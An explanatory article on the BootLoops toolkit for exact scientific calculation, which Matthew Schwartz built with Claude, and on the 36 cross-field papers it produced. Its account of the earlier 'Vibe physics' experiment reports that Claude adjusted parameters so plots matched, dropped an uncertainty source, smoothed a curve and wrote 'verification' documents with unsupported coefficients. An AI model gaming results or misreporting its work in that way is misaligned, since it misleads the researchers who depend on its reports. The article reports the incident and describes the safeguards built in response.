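# The 36 BootLoops papers: carrying exact methods from one science to another

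## What was released in October 2026

BootLoops is an open-source collection of programs for exact calculation in the sciences. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, built it with Claude, Anthropic's large language model, and released it on 1 October 2026. A language model picks the programs a problem needs, runs them, reads the results and writes new programs where none exist. Over about three months, Schwartz and 19 coauthors used BootLoops to write 36 papers. Many are about subjects far from physics, including tropical forests, rare human mutations, Medicare's star ratings and the Voynich manuscript, a late medieval book in a script that nobody can read.

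The project starts from the observation that a science can be stuck for decades on a calculation that another science learned to do long ago. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), the paper that describes the toolkit, gives the example of algorithms that physicists developed for particle collisions, which also work on the integrals biologists need when they compare evolutionary trees. Few people know both subjects well enough to notice, but a language model has a working knowledge of both and can carry the method across, given the right programs. Schwartz acknowledges that no single method in the toolkit is new. He sees his contribution as pooling them in a form that a language model can run and extend.

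### The experiment that came first

BootLoops followed an experiment that went badly for much of the time but ended well. Schwartz described it in *Vibe physics*, one of the two pieces with which Anthropic launched its science blog on 23 March 2026. He began the work in December 2025 to find out whether Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model at the time, could do the kind of project he gives a second-year graduate student, with settled methods and an endpoint he could check himself.

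Schwartz chose a problem about the debris that sprays out when electrons and positrons collide. A single number, the C-parameter, describes the shape of the spray, and experimenters have measured its distribution very precisely. The usual approximations of quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong nuclear force) break down at a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the task was to correct the prediction there. He first gave the whole task to all the leading models in a single prompt, and they all failed.

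So he coached Claude using only text prompts. He did not let himself edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on work by GPT and Gemini. The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through it with one file of notes per task, and by the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots that agreed with simulation.

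When Schwartz read the draft, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors that made them differ. He had asked for an uncertainty band built from three standard sources, but Claude had dropped one because its variations looked too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. It had also produced "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. The worst mistake was in the factorization formula at the start, on which every later result depended. The formula was wrong because Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz spent hours establishing this, then got it fixed with a couple of sentences.

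Getting the results right took about another week. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations and treated agreement among the three as a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed terms. By the end, Claude had written more than 110 drafts, and the project had used 36 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and over 40 hours of computing on his own machine. The paper, which contains a new factorization theorem, took two weeks instead of the usual year. Schwartz thinks it is a valuable contribution to his field, but he concluded that he could not have judged its accuracy without being an expert. That conclusion is awkward for the October papers, because many of them are in fields where he is not an expert.

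### Claude-shaped problems

Sina's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of what Schwartz wrote in October, describes how tiring he found the first collaboration. Claude worked perhaps twenty times as fast as a graduate student, but he had to correct its prose sentence by sentence and keep bringing it back from digressions. For the next project he changed the problems instead of trying to change the model.

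Schwartz explains the change using the physics concept of impedance mismatch. Two systems can each work well but fit together so badly that most of the energy put into one never reaches the other. He sees a similar mismatch between what scientists want from a language model and what the model does well. In his view, Claude and GPT are good at science but are not scientists. A "Claude-shaped" problem is one that suits the model's existing abilities.

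The term has a wide and a narrow sense. Anthropic uses the wide sense, in the summary that introduces Schwartz (2026) in *Claude-shaped science*, for problems "best suited to the capabilities of the current generation of LLM tools". Sina uses the narrow sense for a problem that holds up one discipline because people there haven't heard that mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists solved it long ago. Such a problem calls for some knowledge of everything, a lot of code and very fast reading, but much less judgment about what is worth asking.

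The model case came from Schwartz's own specialty, particle physics. Particle physicists predict the outcomes of collisions using Feynman integrals, each of which gives one contribution to the probability of a process. Solving one of the hardest can earn someone a doctorate. The work takes a great deal of programming and draws on mathematics, physics and computer science, and hardly anyone is good at all three. The answer is easy to test, because a short script can compare the proposed formula, digit by digit, with a direct numerical evaluation of the integral. After the problem with the plots, it is easy to see why this appealed to Schwartz, since adjusting a curve until it looks right cannot make thirty digits agree.

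The wide sense also includes work that uses no theorem from a distant field. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model over the data and code that accompany 4,452 articles in five economics journals, and flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. The task suits the model because it consists of a huge amount of tedious, checkable work.

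### From the summer to the release

Building began in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model was strong at computer security, and Sina reports that Schwartz wanted to find out whether that skill would transfer to scientific computing. He first asked Claude to bring the existing programs for Feynman integrals into one framework and write the missing parts. The programs were in four programming languages, and some methods existed only in published papers, with no public code. In about 20 minutes, Claude reproduced the result of an old paper of Schwartz's that had taken him weeks of programming. It also found an inefficient step in his procedure and supplied a better algorithm that he had not known.

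The work then moved to integrals that nobody had computed, and later beyond particle physics. Schwartz knew that the same integrals turn up in cosmology and string theory. Claude pointed out that a large class of them has the same form as integrals that statisticians use to compare hypotheses about counted data, and those are common in genetics and ecology. According to Anthropic's summary of the essay, the first results in such fields were often correct but of little interest. Schwartz looked for specialists to work with.

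On 1 October he published the toolkit paper, the essay on Anthropic's blog and version 1.0 of the code. The code is on GitHub under the MIT licence, according to both Sina and Goodtech's *Cessez d'apprendre Python*. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The magazine *Science* reported on the project on 16 October, and the online magazine *Singularity Hub* followed on 19 October.

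The reported figures come from Schwartz. According to Sina, he wrote in his essay that he and 19 collaborators started from about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in three months. A Dutch report, WATTBA's *Natuurkundige laat AI rekenmethodes tussen vakgebieden uitwisselen*, also gives 36 papers, three months and 19 colleagues. The toolkit paper gives no total, but its reference list includes 17 companion papers on particular problems, which appeared alongside it, and one more in preparation. Schwartz is the sole author of 11 of the 17. The acknowledgments thank 23 people for advice and collaboration, which is consistent with 19 coauthors.

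The number of fields is less exact. Sina gives 18 and names six of them: particle physics, cosmology, ecology, population genetics, economics and linguistics. Anthropic's summary of the essay mentions "ecology, population genetics, and a dozen other fields", which makes about 14. The two figures need not conflict, since people divide fields differently and might count particle physics and cosmology as one field or two. The figure of 18 is better read as a rough indication that the papers cover many fields.

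Anthropic funded the project. Schwartz was also a visiting researcher at the company and, according to a note in the economics paper, worked on that project as a contractor for Anthropic. The toolkit paper's acknowledgments include the sentence "This is not an official Anthropic project" and add that Anthropic does not endorse the results. Schwartz also states there that AI wrote the BootLoops package, apart from modified copies of other people's public programs, that Claude Fable 5.1 assisted with the paper, and that he takes full responsibility for both. Anthropic also sells the model and published the essay about the work, which is a reason for some caution about the account of how the work went, for which Schwartz is the main source. These ties matter much less for a formula that anyone can check on a laptop.

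### Agents and exact numbers

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop in which the model issues a command, a computer executes it, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. An agent working on an integral can start a program, see from the output that it has run out of precision, rewrite the faulty part and run it again. BootLoops provides the programs for such a loop, and models other than Claude can use them.

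Most of these programs do exact calculation, and a coin is enough to explain what that means. Suppose a coin of unknown bias comes up heads eight times in ten throws. How probable was that particular run of heads and tails, averaged over every bias the coin might have had? If $x$ is the chance of heads, the run has probability $x^8(1-x)^2$, and the average over all $x$ from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^1 x^8(1-x)^2\,dx = \frac{8!\,2!}{11!} = \frac{1}{495}.$$

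The answer is an exact fraction. For $k$ heads in $n$ throws, the same integral equals $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. A formula like this is called a closed form, an explicit expression made of named functions and constants. Anyone can use it to compute the value for any data, to any number of digits.

A Monte Carlo calculation estimates the same number by random sampling. The program draws a bias at random, computes the probability of the run for that bias, repeats this many times and averages the results. For this coin, ten thousand draws typically give an answer about one percent off. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so each further correct digit takes a hundred times as many draws. A coin doesn't need this method, but sampling has been standard practice for decades for many integrals in biology and statistics that run over several unknowns at once and have no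 known formula. The program has to estimate its own error from the same draws, so the error bars, as Schwartz notes, are themselves estimates. If the draws happen to miss a region that contributes a lot, the answer and its error bar can both be wrong.

Numbers also go wrong when nothing is random. Ordinary computer arithmetic, called floating point, keeps about sixteen significant digits of every number and rounds off the rest at each step. Usually this does no harm. Schwartz illustrates the exception with a standard example from numerical analysis, Muller's recurrence. The sequence begins with 2 and −4 (call them $x_0$ and $x_1$), and each later number follows from the two before it:

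$$x_n = 111 - \frac{1}{x_{n-1}}\left(1130 - \frac{3000}{x_{n-2}}\right).$$

The sequence converges to 6, and the true value of $x_{100}$ is about 6.000000016. A computer working with sixteen or even fifty digits returns 100. It returns a value near 6 only when it works with more than about 120 digits.

The cause is visible in the general solution, which is a ratio of sums of powers of 100, 6 and 5. The starting values 2 and −4 make the coefficient of the powers of 100 exactly zero, and this leaves

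$$x_n = \frac{3\cdot 6^{n+1} - 4\cdot 5^{n+1}}{3\cdot 6^{n} - 4\cdot 5^{n}}.$$

The first rounding error turns that zero into a tiny nonzero number. The unwanted part then grows about seventeen times faster per step than the rest and soon dominates. The output shows no sign of the failure, since 100 looks as plausible as 6.

There are two ways to deal with this. A program can compute with whole numbers and fractions and never round. Or it can track a proven limit on the error in each number, and add digits until that limit is small enough. Both count as exact methods here, because the user knows how accurate the computed result is. "Exact" describes only the arithmetic, so an exact answer can still be wrong about real DNA if the model of how DNA changes is poor. Exact methods also take a lot of computation. For evolutionary trees, the amount rises steeply with the number of species, and the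 exact fractions that Schwartz describes are for trees of four or five species.

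## How the model and the toolkit work together

BootLoops divides the work between a language model and ordinary programs. The model decides which calculations to do and in what order, and the programs carry them out. A person chooses the problem and sets the standard the answer must meet.

### One calculation from start to finish

Suppose physicists can evaluate a Feynman integral numerically but have no formula for it. The integral depends on the particles' masses and momenta, so a useful formula has to hold for any values of these. In the toolkit paper, Schwartz describes how the search for such a formula usually goes.

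Claude first works out what kind of formula to expect. It runs a program such as SOFIA, which takes the diagram of the particle process and lists the masses and momenta at which the integral can be singular, meaning that it becomes infinite or stops varying smoothly. Another program, GeoTriage, identifies the geometric shape behind the integral, and this shape determines which functions can appear in the answer. A sphere gives logarithms and their generalizations, while an elliptic curve, which is shaped like the surface of a doughnut, gives more complicated functions.

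Claude then uses a program called Ansatzer to write the most general formula that fits this information, with an unknown coefficient in front of each term. Known properties of the integral, such as the symmetries of its diagram, reduce the number of unknowns to between a hundred and a thousand. For the simplest functions, these properties often determine all the coefficients.

To find the remaining coefficients, Claude needs very accurate values of the integral. A program called Kira expresses the thousands of related integrals in terms of a few "master integrals", and AMFlow.cpp computes those to as many digits as needed. A search algorithm then looks for exact coefficients that reproduce the digits. Finally, a separate numerical calculation has to agree with the formula to at least thirty digits, at points that weren't used to find it.

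For some integrals, a fit of this kind provably cannot work, so Claude solves the integral's differential equations instead. If the toolkit lacks a necessary operation, Claude programs it, tests it on problems with known answers, and keeps it for later use. If no formula passes the final test, Schwartz reports a weaker result, such as a numerical value with a proven limit on its error.

### Why the model never supplies a digit

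Schwartz writes that "at no step is the model asked for a digit." A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, so a number it writes unaided can look right and be wrong. A program computes a number by a definite procedure that anyone can inspect and rerun.

The rule directly addresses one failure of the first experiment, the stray coefficients in Claude's "verification" documents. It helps less with the plots that Claude had adjusted, because a program can adjust a parameter too. The final comparison protects against such adjustments by testing the result at points that the fit never used.

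Exact arithmetic cannot catch the worst mistake in that experiment, the use of a formula from a different physical system, because a program can compute the wrong quantity exactly. For Feynman integrals, the toolkit checks the integrals against the original diagram before the long calculation starts. Problems about forests or genes have no such diagram, so someone who knows the subject has to notice if the setup is wrong. Schwartz also says that no result rests on the model's judgment. This is fair for the arithmetic, but it goes too far where the model helps choose what to calculate.

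### Nine classes of program

Schwartz sorts the main programs into nine classes according to what they do.

| Class | What the programs do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction engines | Express a large family of integrals in terms of a few master integrals, and predict how much memory this will take | Kira, Blade, Seedling |
| Singularities and geometry | Find where an integral can be singular and which functions its formula can contain | PLD, SOFIA, GeoTriage |
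| Differential equations and transport | Find the equations that an integral satisfies, and use them to carry a known value from one point to another | Wayfinder, Annihilator |
| Evaluators | Compute integrals and special functions to hundreds of digits | AMFlow.cpp, Eichler |
| Closure and naming | Find the combination of known constants that equals a long decimal, or show that none exists below a stated size | PSLQ, Lockpick |
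| Ball arithmetic | Store each number as a midpoint and a radius, with the true value provably within the radius | Arb, Baller, ERAS |
| Evidence and statistics | Compute the Bayesian evidence for a hypothesis, which is the probability of the data averaged over the hypothesis's unknown parameters | JaCK & Jill, Mixalot |
| Enumeration and audits | List every possible case with a proof that none is missing, and recalculate published figures | Terrier, Recount |
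| Integrity | Check the output of the other eight classes | Gatekeeper, Trust |

The toolkit began in particle physics, and its first five classes all serve Feynman integrals. Those integrals alone required roughly a hundred new programs. The programs share file formats, so one can take another's output as its input. Some duplication is deliberate. Schwartz kept two older evaluators, pySecDec and FIESTA, because they share no code with the rest of the toolkit. A bug in the other programs is therefore unlikely to appear in these two, and a disagreement between their results can expose it.

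### How the toolkit grew

New programs entered the toolkit in four ways. Some are ports, or translations of public programs. SOFIA, for example, is free, but it runs in Mathematica, a commercial system. Its own code contains the physics and uses Mathematica for routine jobs such as linear algebra. The port translates that code and replaces the Mathematica routines with new libraries written from published algorithms. Schwartz states that nobody tried to reverse-engineer Mathematica. Users of the port don't need a Mathematica licence, and a language model can read and change every layer of the program, which matters when a calculation fails deep inside it.

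Other programs reached a limit in the middle of a problem and needed an upgrade. AMFlow.cpp gives the particles in an integral an artificial mass, starts from a very large mass, where the integral is easy, and follows a differential equation as the mass goes down to zero. Along the way it has to keep different families of solutions apart. At very high precision it had trouble with families that nearly coincided, so Claude rebuilt that part of the solver. BootLoops keeps such changes in a "fork", a full modified copy of the original project. The original authors keep their credit and licence, and can adopt the changes.

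Some methods existed only in papers. In 1957, the mathematician Martin Eichler described a type of integral that later appeared in particle physics, in Feynman integrals whose underlying geometry is an elliptic curve. The program named after him evaluates these integrals to any precision.

When no suitable method had been published, Claude wrote a program from scratch. Public programs could already find where an integral is singular, but Schwartz found none that turned this information into a general formula with a count of the coefficients still to fit. Ansatzer and a companion program, Landau Alphabet, do this. ERAS, a routine that keeps error limits narrow enough to be useful, began the same way during work on linguistic data.

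### Annihilator, from particle physics to evolutionary trees

Schwartz found that most tools written for one problem were useful in later ones. Eichler, for instance, began as a way to evaluate a single function and was later extended to whole families of elliptic curves, then to higher-dimensional shapes. The clearest example is Annihilator, which worked in more than one science without any change to its code.

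Annihilator finds an "annihilating operator", a linear equation that a given function or sequence satisfies. For a sequence, the equation is a recurrence, which gives each number in terms of earlier ones. The coin from the previous section has a very simple recurrence. If $Z(k,n)$ is the average probability of a run with $k$ heads in $n$ throws, one more head changes it to

$$Z(k+1,\,n+1) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}\,Z(k,n).$$

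Eight heads in ten throws gave 1/495. If the next throw is also heads, the new value is $\frac{9}{12}\times\frac{1}{495} = \frac{1}{660}$, with no need to redo the integral. A similar rule covers tails. A program can therefore start from $Z = 1$, the value before any throws, and compute the exact answer for any data with one multiplication per throw.

Feynman integrals have recurrences too. The integrand contains a factor for each internal line of the diagram, raised to a whole-number power. The recurrences are linear equations that connect integrals with different powers. Schwartz's team built Annihilator to find the equations for one family of these integrals, called "banana" integrals after the shape of their diagrams. The program can also prove that no equation of lower order exists.

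When the DNA sequences of four species are aligned, each position shows some pattern of agreement and difference among the species. Under a simple model of how DNA changes, the probability of each pattern is a polynomial in variables that stand for the branch lengths of the evolutionary tree. The probability of all the data is the product of these polynomials, each raised to the number of times its pattern occurs. The Bayesian evidence for a tree is the integral of this product over the branch variables.

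The pattern counts therefore play the same role as the powers in a Feynman integral. Adding another position to the data raises one count by one, which is mathematically the same step as raising a power in the physics problem. Annihilator finds the recurrence for the tree just as it does for the banana integral, although the equations are more complicated than the coin's and involve matrices. Schwartz also used the program on a third problem, a random walk on a cubic lattice.

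The same code accepts both problems, which is better evidence for the idea behind BootLoops than a loose analogy between two fields would be. But a person or a model first had to recognize that pattern counts correspond to powers, and write the biological problem in that form.

### What stays fixed and what accumulates

A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that its training produces. BootLoops never changes them. If Claude spends a week working out how to evaluate a difficult integral, its weights are the same at the end, and a new session can use that work only through the programs and notes that the old one left.

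Schwartz calls BootLoops a "living harness". A harness is the software through which people operate a language model, and this one is "living" because people and the model extend it with every problem. Because it is separate from the model, users can switch to a newer model and keep everything in the toolkit, though Claude did all the computations in the toolkit paper. People can also read what has been added to the toolkit, which they can't do with a change in a model's weights. But a faulty routine also stays in the toolkit for later problems until somebody finds the fault.

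Every program has its own documentation page, and the toolkit comes with plain text files that a model should read before it starts. These explain what each tool does, when to use it, what its output means and how to test the answer. The model should use an existing tool if one is suitable, try to extend one if not, and write a new program only if that fails.

The toolkit also includes working protocols, which are rules of good practice for research with an agent. One is that the model should try a method on made-up cases with known answers before applying it to real data. Another is that it should record the source and precision of every number it checks a result against. Precision matters because a value accurate to twelve digits cannot confirm a result to thirty, and the source matters because a value from the program being tested is not an independent check.

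Gatekeeper, Trust and a preliminary check in Seedling automate some of this. Together they track the precision and origin of reference values, check the results of reductions with separately written code, and compare the integrals with the diagram as described above. The separate code is important because AI wrote most of the toolkit, including many of the tests. It gives more protection than agreement among several models, which was not always reliable in the first experiment. But two programs can still contain the same mistake if both start from the same wrong formula. Schwartz gives no figures for how many errors the integrity programs have caught.

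### How much the human supervises

Schwartz compares BootLoops with three language-model systems from other research groups that leave more of the scientific process to the software. FunSearch (Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2024) pairs a language model with a program that scores its proposals, and it found new constructions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. The AI Scientist (Chris Lu and colleagues, 2024) takes a machine-learning project from the idea to the written paper. Robin, a group of agents from the research organization FutureHouse, searched the literature, formed hypotheses, designed experiments and analysed the data. It proposed a drug for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease, and later laboratory experiments supported the proposal.

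In Schwartz's view, all three aim at autonomous science, while BootLoops is for a model working under human supervision. He describes it as a collection of tools that people would use themselves if they knew about them. The contrast is not absolute, because FunSearch also needs people to decide what its scoring program should reward, and a BootLoops agent plans, programs and corrects itself within a single calculation without a person approving each step. The main difference is that with BootLoops, the scientist chooses the question and decides what counts as an answer.

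Schwartz considers Claude Science a closer relative of BootLoops. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the app brings together the programs that researchers use most and produces results that they can audit. It too can work unattended for some time. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), by a user at the University of Virginia, describes trying the app on the day of its release with a literature review and a long-postponed data project. The app worked alone for a couple of hours and did not get everything right at the first attempt, but the user still thought it a big improvement on earlier ways of doing such work. BootLoops can run inside Claude Science or OpenAI's Codex.

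### Do specialized tools help?

A capable agent can write its own programs, which raises the question of whether a ready-made collection adds much. The toolkit paper reports no trials of the same model with and without BootLoops, but physicists at the University of Alabama and Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, ran such a comparison with a different set of tools. Their paper, *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), describes a system for testing agents in particle physics that lets researchers change the tools while keeping the task, model and scoring the same.

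The larger test concerns a hypothetical particle that interacts only with muons, the heavier relatives of electrons. Such particles could emerge from collisions, fly through shielding and decay inside a detector more than a hundred metres away. For each possible mass, the agent must calculate how strongly the particle has to interact for the detector to record at least three decays. It works out the decay rates, decides which collision products could create the particle, simulates them, follows the particles to the detector and adds up the expected signals. The instructions define the problem completely but don't explain how to solve it.

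Menzo and colleagues tested four combinations of model and software: Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in Codex. Each combination made five attempts with only its built-in tools for handling files and running code, then five more with six additional physics operations and a written guide to part of the simulation. All 20 attempts with the additional operations and guide reached a score of 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3 of the 20 without them.

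The errors were also smaller with the physics tools. The expected signals typically differed from the reference calculation by about 2 to 5 percent with the tools, depending on the model, and by a factor of 1.3 to almost 9 without them. The agents also wrote much less code of their own when they had the tools. Opus 4.8 wrote 1,020 lines in one attempt without them, and called the physics operations 40 times in the matching attempt with them.

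The other test used eight shorter problems. In each, the model had to calculate the rates at which one particle decays into two. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved the problem completely in 6 of 80 attempts with its built-in tools, and in 63 of 80 after the researchers added two operations for symbolic calculation. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, succeeded in all 80 without additional tools. On the long calculation, even the stronger models benefited from additional tools, probably because they had to write many pieces of code, and a mistake in any one could spoil the result.

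The numbers may be misleading, partly because five attempts per condition is very few. In the long test, the tools and the reference answer also share some code, so an agent using the tools may score well because it makes the same choices as the reference, even where other choices might be just as defensible. This worries me less for the short problems, because their answers are definite formulas.

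The gains were also uneven. The tools did not consistently improve the upper limit on the interaction strength. When Menzo and colleagues rescored the attempts on the upper and lower limits alone, GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher without the tools (0.84) than with them (0.81).

In early runs, the GPT models in Codex ignored the physics tools. They started using them only after the researchers added a short instruction saying that the tools were available and that the model should prefer them where they applied. The Claude models in the long test needed no such instruction. BootLoops has far more than six operations, so the files that describe the tools and when to use them may matter as much as the programs.

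## How questions in other fields were found and who helped

Schwartz and his coauthors finished roughly one paper for every eleven problems they considered. Claude proposed many of the links between fields, but it was much worse at judging which ones would interest researchers in those fields, so Schwartz consulted specialists about that.

### How a method moves between fields

A transfer starts when someone notices that two fields use the same calculation. According to WATTBA, Georgia Channing of the AI company Hugging Face told *Science* that physicists rarely spend months reading linguistics to look for methods.

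The link that took the project into biology and statistics was the one that lets Annihilator work on both particle collisions and evolutionary trees. After a change of variables, a Feynman integral has the form

$$\int P_1(x)^{a_1}\,P_2(x)^{a_2}\cdots\,dx,$$

where $x$ stands for several variables at once and each $P$ is a polynomial. The diagram of the particle process determines the polynomials, and the exponents depend on the powers of the internal lines and the dimension of spacetime. If every parameter value is equally likely beforehand, the evidence for a hypothesis about counted data is

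$$\int P_1(x)^{u_1}\,P_2(x)^{u_2}\cdots\,dx.$$

Here each $P$ is the probability of an outcome, and each $u$ is the number of times that outcome occurred, as in $x^8(1-x)^2$ for the coin.

The exponents in the evidence integrals are counts, so they are always whole numbers. Those in the physics integrals usually aren't, because physicists work in slightly more or fewer than four dimensions to control infinities. The relations between neighbouring integrals hold in both cases. Part of the link was already known. Schwartz cites Shaowei Lin, Bernd Sturmfels and Zhiqiang Xu, who in 2009 computed evidence integrals of this kind exactly for small models.

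Next, someone has to write the new problem in the required form, which involves scientific choices as well as algebra. For example, the evidence for an evolutionary tree is an exact fraction only under simple models of how DNA changes and a particular assumption about likely branch lengths. For richer models, the toolkit returns proven upper and lower limits instead. A biologist might reasonably give up the exact fraction to use a richer model.

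Other links between fields are simpler. Medicare turns hospitals' and health plans' quality scores into stars by choosing cut points that keep similar scores together, but its clustering procedure can stop before it reaches the best cut points. In 1958, Walter Fisher published a way to find the best grouping of numbers on a line, and making this link requires only knowing that his method exists, not any particle physics.

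None of these steps shows that the answer is worth having. A match between two calculations shows that a problem can be solved, but researchers in the field may have left their formula unchanged for decades because a rough answer was good enough.

### Correct results that specialists did not need

Schwartz had trouble telling good results from bad ones outside physics. When Claude announced a breakthrough in physics, he could see at once whether it was real, and often it was nonsense, according to Sina. In unfamiliar fields, he had no grounds for objecting. WATTBA reports that he made Claude explain its results until he believed them. That is a weak test for someone outside the field, because a fluent explanation can make a trivial result sound important.

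Schwartz looked for specialists one field at a time. According to Sina, Schwartz admits that they almost always found no technical errors but little of scientific interest. This is probably due in part to how he searched. Looking for places where an exact method could replace an approximation turns up difficult calculations, but not necessarily ones whose results would change anyone's mind.

The best-documented case is a question about forests. The neutral theory of biodiversity, which the ecologist Stephen Hubbell set out in 2001, treats the rise and fall of species in a forest as pure chance. In 2005, Rampal Etienne derived a formula that made an exact test possible in principle. According to Sina, nobody had managed to evaluate it on a large real data set in the 20 years since. Claude did so for the plot on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the most closely studied tropical forest plot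 in the world, and found that the mix of tree species changes 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows.

Schwartz took the calculation to James O'Dwyer, a professor of plant biology and an expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired it but expected most ecologists to be uninterested, because they already knew from experience that chance alone does not explain real forests. He suggested using it instead to find how much change chance can produce, so that ecologists could subtract that amount and study the effects of competition, natural selection and differences in habitat in what remains. Schwartz, O'Dwyer and Claude then built a simple model of the lives of trees that agrees well with the measurements. Schwartz joked that he had been reduced to a "Claude operator" who translated the model's formulas for O'Dwyer. The three are now trying to extend the model to other forests.

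The genetics project developed in much the same way. Claude found an exact solution to a 1992 formula for how natural selection affects rare mutations, then applied it to gnomAD, a public database with the protein-coding DNA of about 730,000 people. Claude was very enthusiastic about the result, but Schwartz was unsure. He wrote to three biologists and eventually brought in Michael Desai, a colleague at Harvard. Desai approved of the mathematics but thought the original question had limited value, so he proposed studying pairs of neighbouring mutations on the same chromosome instead.

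The new question needed different tools, including computer-assisted proofs that one quantity can never exceed another. Claude used them on 5.7 billion pairs of mutations from 113 Gambian genomes. Most of the departure from the standard model of ancestry was due to gene conversion, in which a cell copies a short stretch of DNA from one chromosome onto its partner. This could affect much other work, since nearly all the classical analyses of linked mutations leave out gene conversion.

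Schwartz and Desai still wrote a companion paper on the exact solution to the original question. Even if biologists learn nothing new about mutations from the solution, Schwartz says it can be used as a reference to check the programs that geneticists already run, some of which become inaccurate when selection is strong and samples are large.

The economics project started from a need economists already had. Leading journals require authors to supply their data and code, and checking these packages is slow and tedious. Schwartz joined the economists Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro to build what Sina calls an "AI data editor", which translated about 30,000 programs from commercial systems such as Stata and MATLAB into open-source code and compared the results with the printed tables. The project did not need a theorem from a distant field, and economists already accepted that errors in published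 figures matter.

The main public source for these stories is Schwartz, who had good reason to tell the ones that ended well. It would be useful to know how many specialists looked at a result and could not suggest a better question.

### How automated the work was

The online magazine *Singularity Hub* described the process as automated. In the toolkit paper, Schwartz says BootLoops is for "a language model working under human supervision". Both descriptions are partly right, because the amount of supervision varied between stages.

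Claude carried out the calculations and found many of the links between fields, while O'Dwyer and Desai supplied the questions that specialists cared about. Even in particle physics, Schwartz had to push Claude towards the harder elliptic integrals, because it tended to stay with those that give logarithms.

It is less clear who chose among the candidates. WATTBA reports that Schwartz and specialists picked the most interesting problems, but there were 400 candidates in three months, more than four a day, and Schwartz was also working on the papers. He cannot have studied each candidate closely, so either he dismissed most of them at a glance or Claude did much of the first assessment. If Claude did, it had more influence over the choice of questions than the phrase "human supervision" suggests.

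The economics workflow comes closest to full automation, because nobody could supervise thousands of articles one by one. Besides checking the published results, it made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles, at similar or greater accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues report that it also developed a new extension for 923 articles. The software proposed these extensions itself, but it had to keep to the goals and assumptions of the original article. This is much easier than finding a question that ecologists would care about, because the economists had already explained in each article what they wanted to know.

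### Sunspots that age, and the stress rules of 6,072 languages

The sunspot paper borrows its method from the study of human lifespans. Demographers and doctors measure the risk of death at each age, which for sunspots becomes

$$h(a) = \frac{\text{number of spots that vanish at age } a}{\text{number of spots that reach age } a}.$$

Schwartz's team applied the method to all the sunspots on record since 1874. WATTBA reports that a sunspot's risk of vanishing rises with age, unlike a radioactive atom's risk of decaying, which stays constant.

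A mixture of sunspots that don't age cannot produce a risk of disappearing that rises with age. If each spot's risk were constant, but lower for large spots than for small ones, the small spots would disappear early, the survivors would be mostly large, and the measured risk would fall with age.

The Sun's rotation carries a spot out of view within about two weeks, and counting such spots as dead would create a false jump in the risk of death at that age. Demographers have standard ways to deal with people who leave a study before they die, so their methods are a sensible choice here.

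The linguistics project produced a database of stress rules for 6,072 languages. A stress rule determines which syllable of a word speakers emphasize. In Finnish it is the first, and in Polish it is usually the second to last. There are roughly 7,000 living languages, so the database is large enough to help linguists see how common each rule is. Building it was a "Claude-shaped" task in the wide sense because it involved a huge amount of reading and sorting. Its usefulness will depend on how accurate the entries are, since published descriptions of little-studied languages can be brief or contradict each other. WATTBA's report gives the number of languages but no error rate.

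### The papers that can be identified

Schwartz's reference list gives the titles of the 17 companion papers and one more in preparation. The toolkit paper and the economics paper bring the total to 20 titles. The news reports mention four other projects by subject only.

| Paper | Field | Method | Schwartz's coauthors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Polylogarithmic, elliptic, and Calabi-Yau Feynman integrals from a hybrid bootstrap* | Particle physics | Fitting general formulas to very accurate values | None |
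| *Automated computation of Feynman integrals with BootLoops* | Particle physics | Closed forms for Feynman integrals | None |
| *Bootstrapping elliptic and Calabi-Yau Feynman integrals* | Particle physics | Closed forms, with checks in ball arithmetic | None |
| *Seedling* | Particle physics | Planning the reduction to master integrals | None |
| *Exact methods for string flux vacua* | String theory | Complete enumeration | None |
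| *Baller* | Numerical computing | Ball arithmetic | None |
| *Exact Bayesian evidence for phylogenetic trees* | Evolutionary biology | Exact Bayesian evidence | Scott Edwards, Paul Lewis |
| *JaCK & Jill* | Evolutionary biology | Software for exact Bayesian evidence | Scott Edwards, Paul Lewis |
| *Exact Bayesian evidence for mixture models* | Statistics | Exact Bayesian evidence | Subhabrata Sen |
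| *Measuring shared authorship in the Federalist Papers, Shakespeare and the Bible* | Authorship | Bayesian evidence in closed form | None |
| *An exact solution for the site-frequency spectrum of a selected allele* | Population genetics | Exact fractions | Michael Desai |
| *Controlled inference of transcriptional bursting from single-cell RNA counts* | Cell biology | Ball arithmetic | Martin Hemberg |
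| *The Great Oxidation from a minimal ocean-atmosphere model* | Earth science | Proof that an equilibrium exists and is unique within given limits | David Johnston |
| *How the Voynich Manuscript was written* | Historical texts | Probability models tested on withheld pages | None |
| *Exact versus simulated operating characteristics of published adaptive and Bayesian trial designs* | Clinical trials | Exact sums and integrals in place of simulation | None |
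| *Stars misaligned* | Health policy | Exact search for the best cut points | None |
| *How truncation and rounding affect attainment of the U.S. ozone standard* | Air quality | Exact recalculation from public data | None |
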